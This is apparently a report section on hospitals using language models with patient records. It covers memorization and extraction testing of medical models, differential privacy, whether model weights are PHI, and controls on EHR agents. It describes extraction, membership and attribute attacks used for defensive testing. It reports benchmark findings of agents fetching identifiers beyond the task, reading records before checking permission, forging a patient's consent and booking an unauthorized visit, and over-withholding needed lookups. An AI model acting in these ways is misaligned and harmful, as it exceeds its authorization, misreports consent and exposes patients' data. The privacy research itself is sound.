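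If a hospital de-identifies the notes before fine-tuning, it can use an outside developer more freely and may be able to share the result. The main drawback is the time needed to check the notes. At two minutes each, reviewing all 100,000 would take more than 3,300 hours, while a sample of 5,000 would take about 167. An expert can use a sample to help estimate the remaining risk, but checking it won't remove any identifiers left in the other 95,000 notes. De-identification may also remove details the model needs, such as the exact timing of a drug reaction.

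Synthetic notes are invented records that imitate real ones. Clinicians can write examples without using patient charts, but they are unlikely to produce enough variety. A model can write thousands more, but if it was trained on real notes or has them in its prompt, it may copy a patient's details into the synthetic notes. The hospital then has to check those notes under the same de-identification standards as real ones. Training on synthetic notes may also teach the new model medical errors that the first model introduced.

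The hospital could also leave the model as it is and improve its instructions, search and examples. This creates no new weights to secure, but the hospital pays for a longer prompt with every request. Adding 2,000 tokens of examples to each of 2,000 daily requests would add 4 million tokens a day. The examples should be invented or de-identified so that the hospital doesn't send one patient's PHI with every request about another patient.

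The hospital should try this last option first, because it is the easiest to reverse. If clinicians still find important errors in a blind comparison, the hospital can train a separate adapter on its own servers and check whether it fixes them. If the hospital later wants to share the adapter with another hospital, it would be more cautious to train a new one from de-identified notes.

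## Testing whether a trained model reveals patients

Before a hospital lets more staff use a model fine-tuned on its notes, shares the model with another hospital or publishes it, the hospital needs to know what someone with access to the model could learn about the patients in the training file. It can test this, and the results also bear on the open question of whether the model's weights are PHI.

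### Why models memorize

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next in the training text. General patterns can predict much of a clinical note. For example, "shortness of breath" is likely to follow "denies chest pain" for almost any patient. But no general pattern predicts that Mrs. Alvarez's daughter is a veterinarian, so the model can get that word right only by storing something about her chart. Rare details like this most need to be stored, and they are also the most likely to identify someone.

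A model is more likely to memorize text that is repeated in its training data. Clinicians often copy old notes into new ones, so a sentence about an overdose in 2015 might appear in 12 notes. If the hospital trains the model for three passes over the notes, the model will process that sentence 36 times.

Larger models memorize more of their training data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, tested Meditron, a medical model, on clinical guidelines from its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a document and checked whether its continuation matched the original for at least 30 tokens in a row. The version with 7 billion weights did this in 10.5% of tests and the version with 70 billion in 21.8%. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the general model from which Meditron was built,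 did so in 1.2%.

Extra passes over the data also increase memorization, and stopping when the model stops improving does not prevent this. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on hospital records, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Three more passes raised memorization from 7.5% to 11.6% and made the diagnoses worse.

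Further training on other material doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorized. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on exam questions and compared the guideline passages it reproduced before and after. Both versions reproduced 62% to 87% of the passages that at least one of them reproduced, depending on the length of the prompt.

### Three kinds of test

Researchers look for memorized patient data in three main ways:

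- In a text-recovery test, they give the model something an outsider might know about a patient and compare its output with the patient's notes word for word.
- In a membership test, they check whether the model's behavior shows that a person's records were in the training file. If the file came from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis.
- In an attribute test, they check whether the model discloses a hidden fact about a person, such as a psychiatric illness, in any wording.

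*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* describes a 2021 study in which simple tests recovered no meaningful patient information from BERT, a small model trained on hospital notes. But BERT fills in missing words rather than writing whole notes, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### Recovering text word for word

Li and colleagues' hospital experiment used records from patients admitted through Yale New Haven Health's emergency department between 2014 and 2024. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to list diagnoses from a patient's history and laboratory results. The training file held 10,000 records, one per patient, with the identifiers left in. For the test, they assumed an attacker already had the first 50 to 500 tokens of a record.

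Given 50 tokens of a record, the better-performing model, Med-Llama-3, reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest in 4.6% of cases. Given 500 tokens, it did so in 30.5%. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 0% and 8.8%. The model had presumably never seen these records at that point, so the 8.8% mostly reflects how predictable clinical text is after 500 tokens. A hospital that doesn't compare its model's results with those from before fine-tuning will overstate its leak rate.

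The researchers then searched 10,000 outputs of the other model for identifiers, using an automated detector and checking each hit against the patient's record. They confirmed 3,192 identifiers, of which 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The study defined identifiers more broadly than HIPAA does. It included the names of clinicians and hospitals, so a radiologist's signature counted as a name, and the total isn't the number of patients exposed.

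They also read 200 outputs that overlapped heavily with the source records and found 30 identifiers that the detector had missed. Of these, 23 were mentions of gender, five were dates or ages, and two were locations. Gender is not on HIPAA's list, so at most seven of the missed identifiers count under HIPAA. The outputs also contained 98 other sensitive details, including 19 about substance use or similar history and 34 about family members. Removing names and dates before training would leave many of these details in the model, although they would be harder to connect to a person.

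*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation* tested attackers who know much less about a patient than the first page of the record would tell them. Its researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, for three passes on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices. They chose only patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV.

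When the researchers supplied only facts such as age, sex and occupation, an average of 4.8% of each generated note matched the patient's real notes. They then supplied the patient's name and birth date, along with the date, clinician and location of the latest visit. Most of this information appears on an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one passage of 30 or more tokens from that patient's notes. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, so details of one visit also produced text from notes on other visits.

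Much of the memorized text was harmless. Templates, such as "negative for chest pain", accounted for 36% of the memorized tokens. About 45% of the memorized passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. But most passages from the history of the present illness were clinically revealing and unique to one patient.

Copied-forward notes probably made this worse. Of the passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. The researchers did not train a model without the duplicates, so they could not measure how much the copying contributed. A hospital can still remove repeated passages within each chart before training, which also saves computing time.

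The model had also trained for too long. Its predictions for unseen patients were best after the first pass and got worse after the second and third, but the published results come from the third. A hospital that stopped after one pass would probably see less leakage.

### Inferring a hidden diagnosis

A model can reveal a diagnosis without copying any text, but it can also guess one correctly. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish memorization from guessing in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. They tested EHRMamba2, which reads and predicts sequences of medical codes rather than notes. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a de-identified set of hospital records available to researchers.

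The attacker in this test knew a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record. The researchers removed codes directly related to the condition they were looking for. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Condition | Age only | 10 codes | 50 codes |
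|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

These increases don't prove memorization, because a good clinician would also guess better with 50 codes than with none. One patient's record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of its simulated futures for that patient, which is a reasonable medical inference. The model also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of futures for a 48-year-old, which is harder to explain because the model was given little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit.

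The researchers investigated such cases by changing only the patient's age. If a prediction disappears after a small change in age, the model may be recalling one person. In two cases they examined, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions held for patients of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. The method can't settle every case because the real risk of many conditions also varies with age.

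*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation* used a stronger control, a group of similar patients whose notes were not used to train the model. For each diagnosis, the researchers selected 200 patients from the training file and 200 from outside it. Half of each group had the diagnosis, and the groups were matched on age, sex and number of notes. A model that only makes good guesses should do equally well on both groups, so if it does better on the patients it trained on, the difference comes from their notes.

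| What the attacker knows | Mean AUROC for patients in the training file | Lead over unseen patients |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same and the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, the name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, birth date and details of the latest visit | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Given the visit details, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, which were 0.29 and 0.32 higher than its scores for unseen patients. A relative or a billing clerk could have those details.

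The scores count only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which for HIV meant 62 of 200. About 46% of patients in the test group had HIV, compared with 1% in the training file. Every output that attributed HIV to a patient based on visit details was correct, but this may partly reflect the high rate of HIV in the test group. Suppose a model reveals HIV for 30 of every 100 patients who have it and wrongly attributes it to one of every 100 who don't. If the two groups were the same size, 97% of its disclosures would be correct. Among 10,000 patients of whom 1% have HIV, it would make 30 correct disclosures and 99 false ones, so only 23% would be correct. The false disclosures could still harm the patients they name.

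The scoring also needed human correction. A language model judged whether each output disclosed a diagnosis. In a check of 300 outputs, 19 of its 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because it had treated symptoms as a diagnosis. Reviewers then checked 1,084 positive verdicts based on symptoms alone and reversed 890 of them.

### Inferring membership

Tonekaboni and colleagues also ran a membership test on EHRMamba2, comparing 10,000 samples from the training and test files. Even with 1,024 tokens of each patient's record, the scores for the two groups overlapped almost completely, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is reassuring for that model on average, but a few patients with unusual records could still be easy to recognize.

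*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle et al., 2026) gives an example of the possible harm. A researcher has a tissue slide from a known patient and access to a public model trained on slides from people with breast cancer. If the model responds to the slide as it does to images it was trained on, the researcher can infer that the patient was in the breast cancer group, even if the model produces no text about the patient.

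### Why the leak rates differ

The experiments on Yale's records and the family practices' notes both counted matches of at least 30 tokens, but one produced 4.6% and the other 95.9%. These results don't show that the second model leaks 20 times as much.

| | Yale records | MIMIC-IV codes | Family practice notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers in training data | Left in | Removed | Left in |
| Data per patient | One record | A sequence of codes | 14 notes on average |
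| Attacker starts with | First 50–500 tokens of the record | Age or first 10–50 codes | Public facts, visit details or part of a note |
| A hit means | 30 tokens match the rest of that record | A sensitive code appears | 30 tokens match any of the patient's notes |
| Version tested | Best on unseen records | One released design, trained on public data | After the third pass, past its best |

A family practice patient with 14 notes offers many more chances for a match than a Yale patient with one. Many passages also appeared repeatedly in the family practice model's training, which continued after the model stopped improving on new patients. Each figure applies to one model, one set of records and one kind of attacker.

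Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) propose judging results like these by how much an attacker must already know and what the model then reveals. Their paper applies this approach to six invented scenarios and reports no experiment or leak rate. In one scenario, a hospital's writing assistant completes Patient A's discharge note with a line from Patient B's record, including a name and a phone number. This can happen without an attacker if a busy clinician accepts the suggestion. In another, a public model returns text that is close to a real triage note but contains no name, and the patient can be identified only with the help of clues posted online. Both are leaks, but the first needs to be fixed before any clinician uses the tool.

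This paper, the EHRMamba2 study and the family practice study share three researchers, so their agreement about context is not independent confirmation. Their approach is still more useful to a hospital than a single percentage.

### What to measure before release

The hospital has to prepare the test before training, because it needs a comparison group of patients whose charts the model hasn't seen. It could keep the charts of 500 patients out of the training file. It could also add notes about invented patients, some once and some ten times, then check which of them the trained model can reproduce. This shows how repetition affects leakage without using any real person's private information.

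After training, the hospital should test the model by prompting it with information its likely users will have. Users of a clinician-only summarizer will have most of the chart, while users of a public model will have public facts, appointment details and perhaps a leaked page. When counting what the model reveals, the hospital should exclude template text, subtract what the model can produce about patients who weren't in the training data, and report sensitive diagnoses separately. Staff should read a sample of the outputs, since both studies that relied on automated screening found errors in the screening.

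A small sample can't rule out rare leaks. Suppose the 100,000 notes in the earlier example cover 7,000 patients. If the hospital tests 300 of them and finds no leaks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 70 patients. (When a sample contains no leaks, the approximate upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the sample size.) The hospital has the complete training file, so it can test everyone. Generating 1,000 tokens for each of the 7,000 patients takes 7 million tokens, less than 1% of what the hospital's chart summaries could use in a day.

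An organization that plans to release a model should test the exact version it will release and repeat the tests after any further training. If it releases the weights, it has to assume that others will try harder to extract patient information, because it can't limit the number of attempts or watch for suspicious ones. Output filters are a weak defense in this case. They can block known kinds of leak, but the information stays in the weights, and anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

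### Differential privacy

Tests can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none. Differential privacy is a training method that limits in advance how much any one person's data can affect the finished model.

Suppose the hospital could train a model once with Mrs. Alvarez's notes and once without them. Training involves random choices, so each file could lead to many different models. For any set *S* of possible models, differential privacy guarantees that:

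P(training with her notes gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training without them gives a model in *S*) + δ

The same must hold with the two files swapped. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy parameter, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Mrs. Alvarez is in the training file, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. The limit is 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 99.97% when it is 8. Real attacks usually achieve much less than these worst cases, but a vendor that advertises differential privacy with an ε of 8 is offering a weak guarantee.

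The usual method of protecting patients' details is applied during training. At each step, the software calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. The cap limits the influence of an unusual patient, and the noise hides what remains. This also suppresses useful rare facts, such as a drug reaction that appears in only three charts, because the software has little way to distinguish them from private details.

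The hospital must also ask what counts as one example. For medical records, the privacy guarantee should cover everything about a patient. If epsilon is 2 for each note and a patient has 14 notes, the limit for the whole patient is 28, which is practically no guarantee. Text copied forward from one note to another causes the same problem.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much private training reduces a model's performance. Google trained this model of 1 billion weights from scratch with an epsilon of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorization, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. VaultGemma learned from general text, so its results do not show how many diagnoses a hospital model would get wrong. Private fine-tuning usually reduces accuracy less, because the model already has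 its general abilities before the private training begins. A hospital would have to compare private and ordinary versions on its own tasks, and check rare diseases separately.

Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from making correct inferences about patients. If the model learns from the notes that a certain combination of drugs usually means HIV, it can infer that Mrs. Alvarez has HIV from the drugs she takes, whether or not her notes were in the training data.

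### Are the weights PHI?

If a model's weights are PHI, the hospital needs a HIPAA permission to send them to anyone, must protect them under the Security Rule, and may have to report a stolen copy as a breach. If the weights are not PHI, HIPAA does not stop the hospital from publishing them.

The argument that model weights are PHI starts from the definition, which covers information in any form. Weights are unreadable, but so are encrypted records, which HHS still treats as PHI. HHS has also written that electronic PHI in prediction models is protected. Under this argument, weights can be PHI even though the attackers in these experiments already knew the patient's name and did not need the model to identify anyone. A hospital's record system also returns a chart only to someone who enters a name or number, and nobody doubts that it contains PHI.

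The opposing argument is that weights mostly describe patterns across many patients. A hospital calculates its average length of stay from PHI, but the average is not PHI. HHS said that any electronic PHI in a model is protected, but not that every model trained on PHI contains some. HHS also asked for comments on whether its understanding of how the Security Rule applies to new technologies was incomplete. If all weights trained on PHI were PHI, the law would treat a model that reproduces patient charts the same as one from which nobody can recover patient information, and hospitals would have less reason to train carefully.

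A middle view is that whether a model is PHI depends on what someone could extract from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. This view fits HIPAA's text best, because whether there is a reasonable basis to believe that information can identify someone depends on the facts rather than the file format. On this view, the family practice model's weights are PHI, because a few appointment details are enough to recover passages from a patient's history. Yale's model is a harder case because an attacker needs the start of a record, which a former employee or an insurer might have but a stranger would not. A model that passes careful tests for every patient would not be PHI.

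The main weakness of this view is that a model's status can change while its weights stay the same. Someone may discover a better extraction method a year after the hospital publishes the model, and the hospital can't recall the copies. Neither OCR nor any court has said how small the risk must be.

Expert determination is a workable procedure in the meantime. An expert could base the finding on the test results, the training method and the intended recipients. Safe harbor doesn't suit weights, because nobody can find and delete the dates in billions of numbers. It could apply to the notes before training, but it also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the notes can identify someone, and a successful extraction might give the hospital that knowledge. In their 2026 paper, Tonekaboni and colleagues call the application of this requirement to model leaks legally uncertain.

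The legal status of a model's output is clearer than that of its weights. If a hospital's model reproduces a real patient's name and diagnosis from its training data, that text is protected health information, whether or not the weights are.

### The European test

European regulators have gone further in answering the question. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted a version of the middle view. It issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) after the Irish regulator asked how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to AI models.

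The EDPB concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To be anonymous, a model must pose only an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training file directly from it, and only an insignificant risk that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. A model built to provide personal data about people in its training file, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

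Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify patients. The relevant factors include the training data, the way the developer releases the model, the other information an attacker could get, the cost of getting it, and the available technology. The assessment must cover direct access to the model, even if the developer plans to offer it only through a controlled interface. The developer has to supply the evidence for this assessment.

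The EDPB's standard is stricter than expert determination under HIPAA in two ways. A HIPAA expert considers the anticipated recipient, whereas the EDPB also includes people who get the model unintentionally, for example through a leak. The EDPB also requires the risk to be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average risk is not enough if the data of one patient with a rare disease is easy to extract. HIPAA requires a "very small" risk but doesn't specify whether the expert must assess the average patient or the most exposed one.

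HIPAA generally stops applying to a model once it lawfully leaves the organizations HIPAA covers. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a model that is not anonymous remains personal data when another company receives it, and that company should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its operation, even if the training was unlawful. Regulators can still penalize the training, but the company may be able to keep using the model. A deletion order like the FTC's against Everalbum would go further by requiring that the model itself be deleted.

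## Giving an agent access to records and tools

A model that has memorized no patient data can still expose patients' information if a hospital connects it to the record system. An agent chooses which records to fetch while it works, so the hospital has to limit its access before it starts.

### How an agent reaches a record

An agent usually reads records through FHIR, the exchange format that Stanford's ChatEHR also uses. FHIR divides a record into resources such as Observation, which includes laboratory results, and DocumentReference, which includes clinical notes. Software reads or changes resources by sending short web requests. In *MedAgentBench* (2025), a test of medical agents, the model writes a GET command to read data and a POST command to add data. In 2024, 93% of hospitals had FHIR interfaces, up from 84% in 2019, according to *Beyond Traditional APIs* (2026) from ASTP/ONC, the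 HHS office for health technology.

An agent has to choose which parts of a record to read, because a complete record can be too long for a model. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 clinical questions, using records that averaged about 3 million tokens each.

A connector presents these requests to the model as a list of tools. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. An MCP server supplies a name and description for each tool, such as "get recent laboratory results", and runs the tools the model picks. CharmHealth, a record-system vendor, released an MCP server in February 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *CharmHealth Launches MCP Server to Give AI Direct Access to the EHR*). On November 18, Epic, which supplies record systems to many US hospitals, announced that outside agents will be able to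 read its customers' records through MCP. It plans pilots by the end of 2026 and wider availability by the end of March 2027.

Using MCP does not change anyone's status under HIPAA, so a company that hosts a server handling the hospital's PHI is still a business associate. Developers also need to check which server they connect to. Epic, for example, runs a public MCP server for its technical documentation and warns that it is not meant for PHI.

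### Scopes and credentials

Before the record system answers a request, the agent's software must present a token, a temporary digital pass. The token carries scopes, which define what the software may do. *SMART on FHIR Obligations and Capabilities*, a draft guide from HL7, the organization that maintains FHIR, specifies their format. Each scope starts with "patient", "user" or "system", followed by a resource type and letters for the permitted actions, such as "r" for read and "s" for search.

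| Scope | What the agent can read |
|---|---|
| system/DocumentReference.rs | Notes and documents of every patient open to the agent's own account |
| user/DocumentReference.rs | Notes and documents of every patient whose chart Dr. Lin may open |
| patient/DocumentReference.rs | All of Mrs. Alvarez's notes and documents |
| patient/Observation.rs, limited to the laboratory category | Mrs. Alvarez's laboratory results |

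An agent can work with credentials borrowed from a clinician or with its own. If it borrows Dr. Lin's, the record system checks each request against Dr. Lin's permissions. *Authorization Scopes*, from the record vendor Greenway Health, explains that scopes can then only narrow those permissions. If the agent has its own credentials, the record system checks a background account, which doesn't identify the person, if any, who started the task.

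Epic calls the second arrangement "backend" access and advises developers to avoid it whenever possible, so that Epic's security checks apply to the actual user. Yet Epic's MCP tools for outside agents will start with backend access only. The company says its plans may change, but a hospital that joins the pilot will have to run some of the checks on individual users itself.

### One referral, call by call

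Suppose Mrs. Alvarez had a stomach bleed in 2019 and takes warfarin, so Dr. Lin asks an agent to refer her to a gastroenterologist at another practice. A vendor runs the model under a business associate agreement (BAA), and the hospital's own software runs the tools. In the table, "outsider" means any recipient that is not the hospital's business associate.

| Step | What happens | Status under HIPAA |
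|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr. Lin's request goes to the model | Disclosure to a business associate |
| 2 | The agent searches for the patient and gets the matches | Use, then disclosure to a business associate |
| 3 | The agent reads her medications, laboratory results and notes on bleeding | Use, then disclosure to a business associate |
| 4 | The agent searches a public directory for gastroenterologists in town | Neither, if the query contains no PHI |
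| 5 | The agent asks her insurer whether the visit needs approval | Disclosure to an outsider, for payment |
| 6 | The agent saves a draft letter in her chart | Use |
| 7 | The agent sends the letter and selected notes to the specialist | Disclosure to an outsider, for treatment |

In each of steps 2 and 3, the hospital uses PHI when its software fetches a record and discloses PHI when the software returns the record to the vendor's model.

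A search by surname in step 2 might return four patients named Alvarez, and the hospital would send the vendor three other people's names and birth dates unnecessarily. The hospital can avoid this by having its software supply the record number from the chart Dr. Lin already has open. In step 4, the agent needs only a specialty and a town. If it added Mrs. Alvarez's name and diagnosis to the query, the hospital would disclose PHI to the directory's owner, probably without a BAA.

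HIPAA permits steps 5 and 7 without Mrs. Alvarez's authorization, but the minimum necessary standard applies only to the disclosure to the insurer. The specialist may need the full history of her bleeding, while the insurer may need only a diagnosis code and the requested service. An agent that sends both the same documents will probably send the insurer too much.

The agent could also send the letter to the wrong practice if two have similar names. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, treats sending the right data to the wrong recipient, or for the wrong purpose, as a privacy violation. Checking the letter for accuracy would not catch this mistake, so Dr. Lin should confirm the recipient before the agent sends anything.

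### Identifying the agent

As of December 6, 2026, HHS does not appear to have issued any guidance specific to AI agents. Its January 2026 security newsletter covers hardening computer systems in general. Hospitals therefore have to apply the existing rules, which already address access by software. Under 45 CFR 164.312(a), a hospital must limit access to electronic PHI to "persons or software programs" that it has granted access rights.

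The same provision requires a unique name or number for identifying and tracking each user. Whether an agent counts as a user is less clear, because the Security Rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access. In *AI Agents, HIPAA, and the PHI Access Problem*, the security vendor Kiteworks applies the requirement to agents and points out that the Security Rule has no exemption for them. Applying it to agents is sensible, although Kiteworks also treats the January 2025 proposal as if HHS had adopted it.

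A hospital has a practical reason to give each agent its own identity. If an agent works under a doctor's login, the access log will show that the doctor opened every chart the agent opened. If all the hospital's agents share one account, investigators can see that software opened a chart but not who asked it to. The log should name the agent, the person who started the task and the task itself.

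The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security standards many organizations follow, is working on this problem. Its draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project on the subject. The draft covers how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, November 2026). The draft is not a standard, and HIPAA does not require hospitals to follow it.

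### Why broad permissions defeat role-based limits

The Privacy Rule requires limits on each role's access to PHI, which work reasonably well when each person has one job. But MedCity News (2026) reported that Epic's tool for building agents lets hospitals redesign processes that span scheduling, referrals and the patient portal, sometimes within days or weeks. An agent that handles all three needs the combined permissions of several jobs.

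Staff can use an agent to learn information that their own accounts would hide. Suppose a scheduler who may see appointment times but not psychiatric notes asks the agent why a patient keeps missing visits, and the agent reads a psychiatrist's note and answers. Even if the hospital had a good reason for every permission it gave the agent, the scheduler has received PHI that the hospital's policy withholds from schedulers.

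Role-based limits also rely on people working slowly and facing consequences for misuse. A referral clerk with access to 100,000 charts might open 60 a day, and could be fired for opening a neighbor's. An agent with the same access that opened ten charts a second would open all 100,000 in under three hours.

Vendors' setup instructions can encourage broad access. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, provides a checklist for connecting Amazon Connect Health to Epic. It includes giving a background account "access to all resources", though this may mean only the resources the guide lists. The setup guide for Query Connector, a public health tool, tells users to register it as a backend system and select all of Epic's incoming interfaces. The guide does not describe Query Connector as an AI agent, but a hospital that set up an agent this way would have little control over the purpose of each request.

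### When the agent opens a chart nobody asked for

Software has no duties under HIPAA, so the organization that runs an agent is responsible for what the agent does. If a hospital's agent opens the wrong Mrs. Alvarez's chart, the hospital has used PHI without a permitted purpose. If the chart then goes to the vendor's model, the hospital has also improperly disclosed PHI. HIPAA's definition of use includes analysis, so the fact that no person read the chart would be a weak defense. A separate breach assessment determines whether the hospital must notify the patient.

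If a vendor's AI agent opens charts that the vendor's BAA doesn't allow it to use, OCR can penalize the vendor directly. The hospital may also be liable under 45 CFR 160.402(c) if the vendor is its "agent" in the older legal sense. That depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to control how the vendor does the work. A hospital that directs the vendor's work from task to task takes on more risk than one that buys a fixed service.

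A contract can set who pays for a privacy breach, but it doesn't remove the hospital's duties to patients. For example, Epic's terms for outside developers make the developer solely responsible, as between the two companies, for privacy breaches that arise from its product.

### What experiments have measured

Some of the best-known tests of medical agents measure whether the agent completes the task, and their design can hide privacy failures. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), each task runs on a separate server that the researchers loaded with the relevant patient's record, so the test cannot show whether an agent would open other patients' charts.

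*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested whether agents fetch identifiers they don't need. The researchers ran 374,000 trials with five models and 100 invented patients. One tool returned ten kinds of identifier, including names, addresses and Social Security numbers, and two others returned clinical facts without identifiers. Five of the nine tasks, including staging kidney disease, needed only the clinical facts. The researchers put traceable values in the identity fields to detect whether a model fetched them and whether its answer included them.

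When users simply asked for the clinical task, three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) fetched identifiers needlessly in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. At the hypothetical hospital's 2,000 requests a day, that would mean 6 to 26 needless lookups daily. The rate rose to between 43% and 76% when the user claimed without evidence that someone had already approved the access. These figures exclude trials in which the model had system instructions to gather everything.

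Under the strictest privacy policy, 48% to 93% of the three models' needless lookups left no identifier in the answer. A hospital that reviewed only the answers would miss those lookups. The lookups didn't clearly improve the answers.

The other two models did better. GPT-5.5 made no needless lookups under the two stricter policies, and Claude Opus 4.8 made none under any policy. However, when told to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, Claude also skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required, such as finding an insurance number.

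These rates don't measure HIPAA violations. Lee and colleagues judged every lookup separately, which is stricter than HIPAA's role-based approach. They also kept identifiers apart from clinical facts, whereas real notes mix the two. A known patient's lab results are PHI even without a name attached.

Agents also tend to read records before checking whether they have permission. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) reports 6,246 runs of business agents, about half of them with the agent lacking permission for what the task involved. Those runs produced 1,115 violations. In 78.3% of the violations, the agent read protected material before it had seen the rule governing access, usually at its first step. That share depends partly on the choice of tasks, 42% of which restricted reading. In a hospital, checking permission after reading a record is too late, because the PHI has already reached the model.

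An agent can also falsely claim that a patient gave permission. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act for patients, and in all 16 runs the agent put a false patient authorization on a consent form. In one run, the patient had let the agent contact his primary care office. The agent certified that he had reviewed when its authority would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him. It then booked a visit with a wheelchair clinic he had not authorized and told the clinic he had consented. A hospital's agent should be able to attach an authorization the patient has signed, but not create one.

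Adding more agents creates more places where PHI can leak. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) used 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and business. Sensitive data appeared in the final output of 27.2% of runs with several agents, compared with 43.2% of runs with one agent. But counting internal channels, such as messages between agents, raised the rate for several agents to 68.9%.

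Models may also disclose more patient information when the recipient is described as software. In an example from *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), a model withheld all nine fields about a patient. When the researchers changed only the description of the recipient, to an automated agent, the model disclosed all nine. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it is a reason to test a referral agent with the receiving practice's software as well as with human readers.

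Telling a model to follow the law only partly prevents privacy violations. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes 81 requests that a chat model could not fulfill directly without a privacy breach, including 13 that involved oversharing and eight that involved misdirected email. Instructing the models to comply with HIPAA and the GDPR reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

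### Narrow permissions for one task

Instead of a broad account, the hospital could give the agent a permission that lasts only as long as the task. When Dr. Lin starts the referral, the hospital's software could issue a token that lets the agent read Mrs. Alvarez's medications, laboratory results and notes for 15 minutes. The agent would need a second permission to send anything, which Dr. Lin would grant after checking the recipient and the attachments. If hostile text in a document misdirected the agent, the agent could still reach only one chart instead of 100,000.

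FHIR scopes alone are not precise enough to limit an agent to the records and purpose of a particular task. HL7 requires certified systems to support a scope limited to laboratory results, but it only recommends support for one limited to clinical notes. A clinical notes scope would cover nearly all of Mrs. Alvarez's 300 notes, not just the 12 about bleeding or her warfarin dose. The format also has no field for purpose, so a token issued for a referral could also be used for a research project.

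The hospital can build the missing limits into the tools. It could replace a general tool for reading documents with one that searches the current patient's notes for a stated problem and returns only the matches. The tool could exclude psychotherapy notes and block requests from users whose role does not include referrals. This takes more work than selecting every interface because the hospital would have to build and maintain a tool for each common task.

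A gate can check the remaining requests before they run. Lee and colleagues tested three gates on 1,356 unnecessary and 3,832 necessary lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy.

| Gate | Unnecessary lookups allowed | Necessary lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro checking its own requests | 12 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 checking them | 0 | 22 |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

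The fixed rule was bound to score perfectly because it used the same labels the researchers used to score the gates. The researchers also gave both models the rule for deciding which tasks needed identifiers. A hospital would have to write that rule itself, and real requests will often be harder to classify. Still, when the software has already recorded that Dr. Lin clicked "prepare referral", a fixed rule costs less than a second model and sends no PHI to another vendor.

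A gate will sometimes block a lookup needed for a patient's care, so clinicians need a way to override it. Lee and colleagues recommend that the hospital log each override and require the user to attest to the need for it. They warn that staff may otherwise look for ways around the gate.

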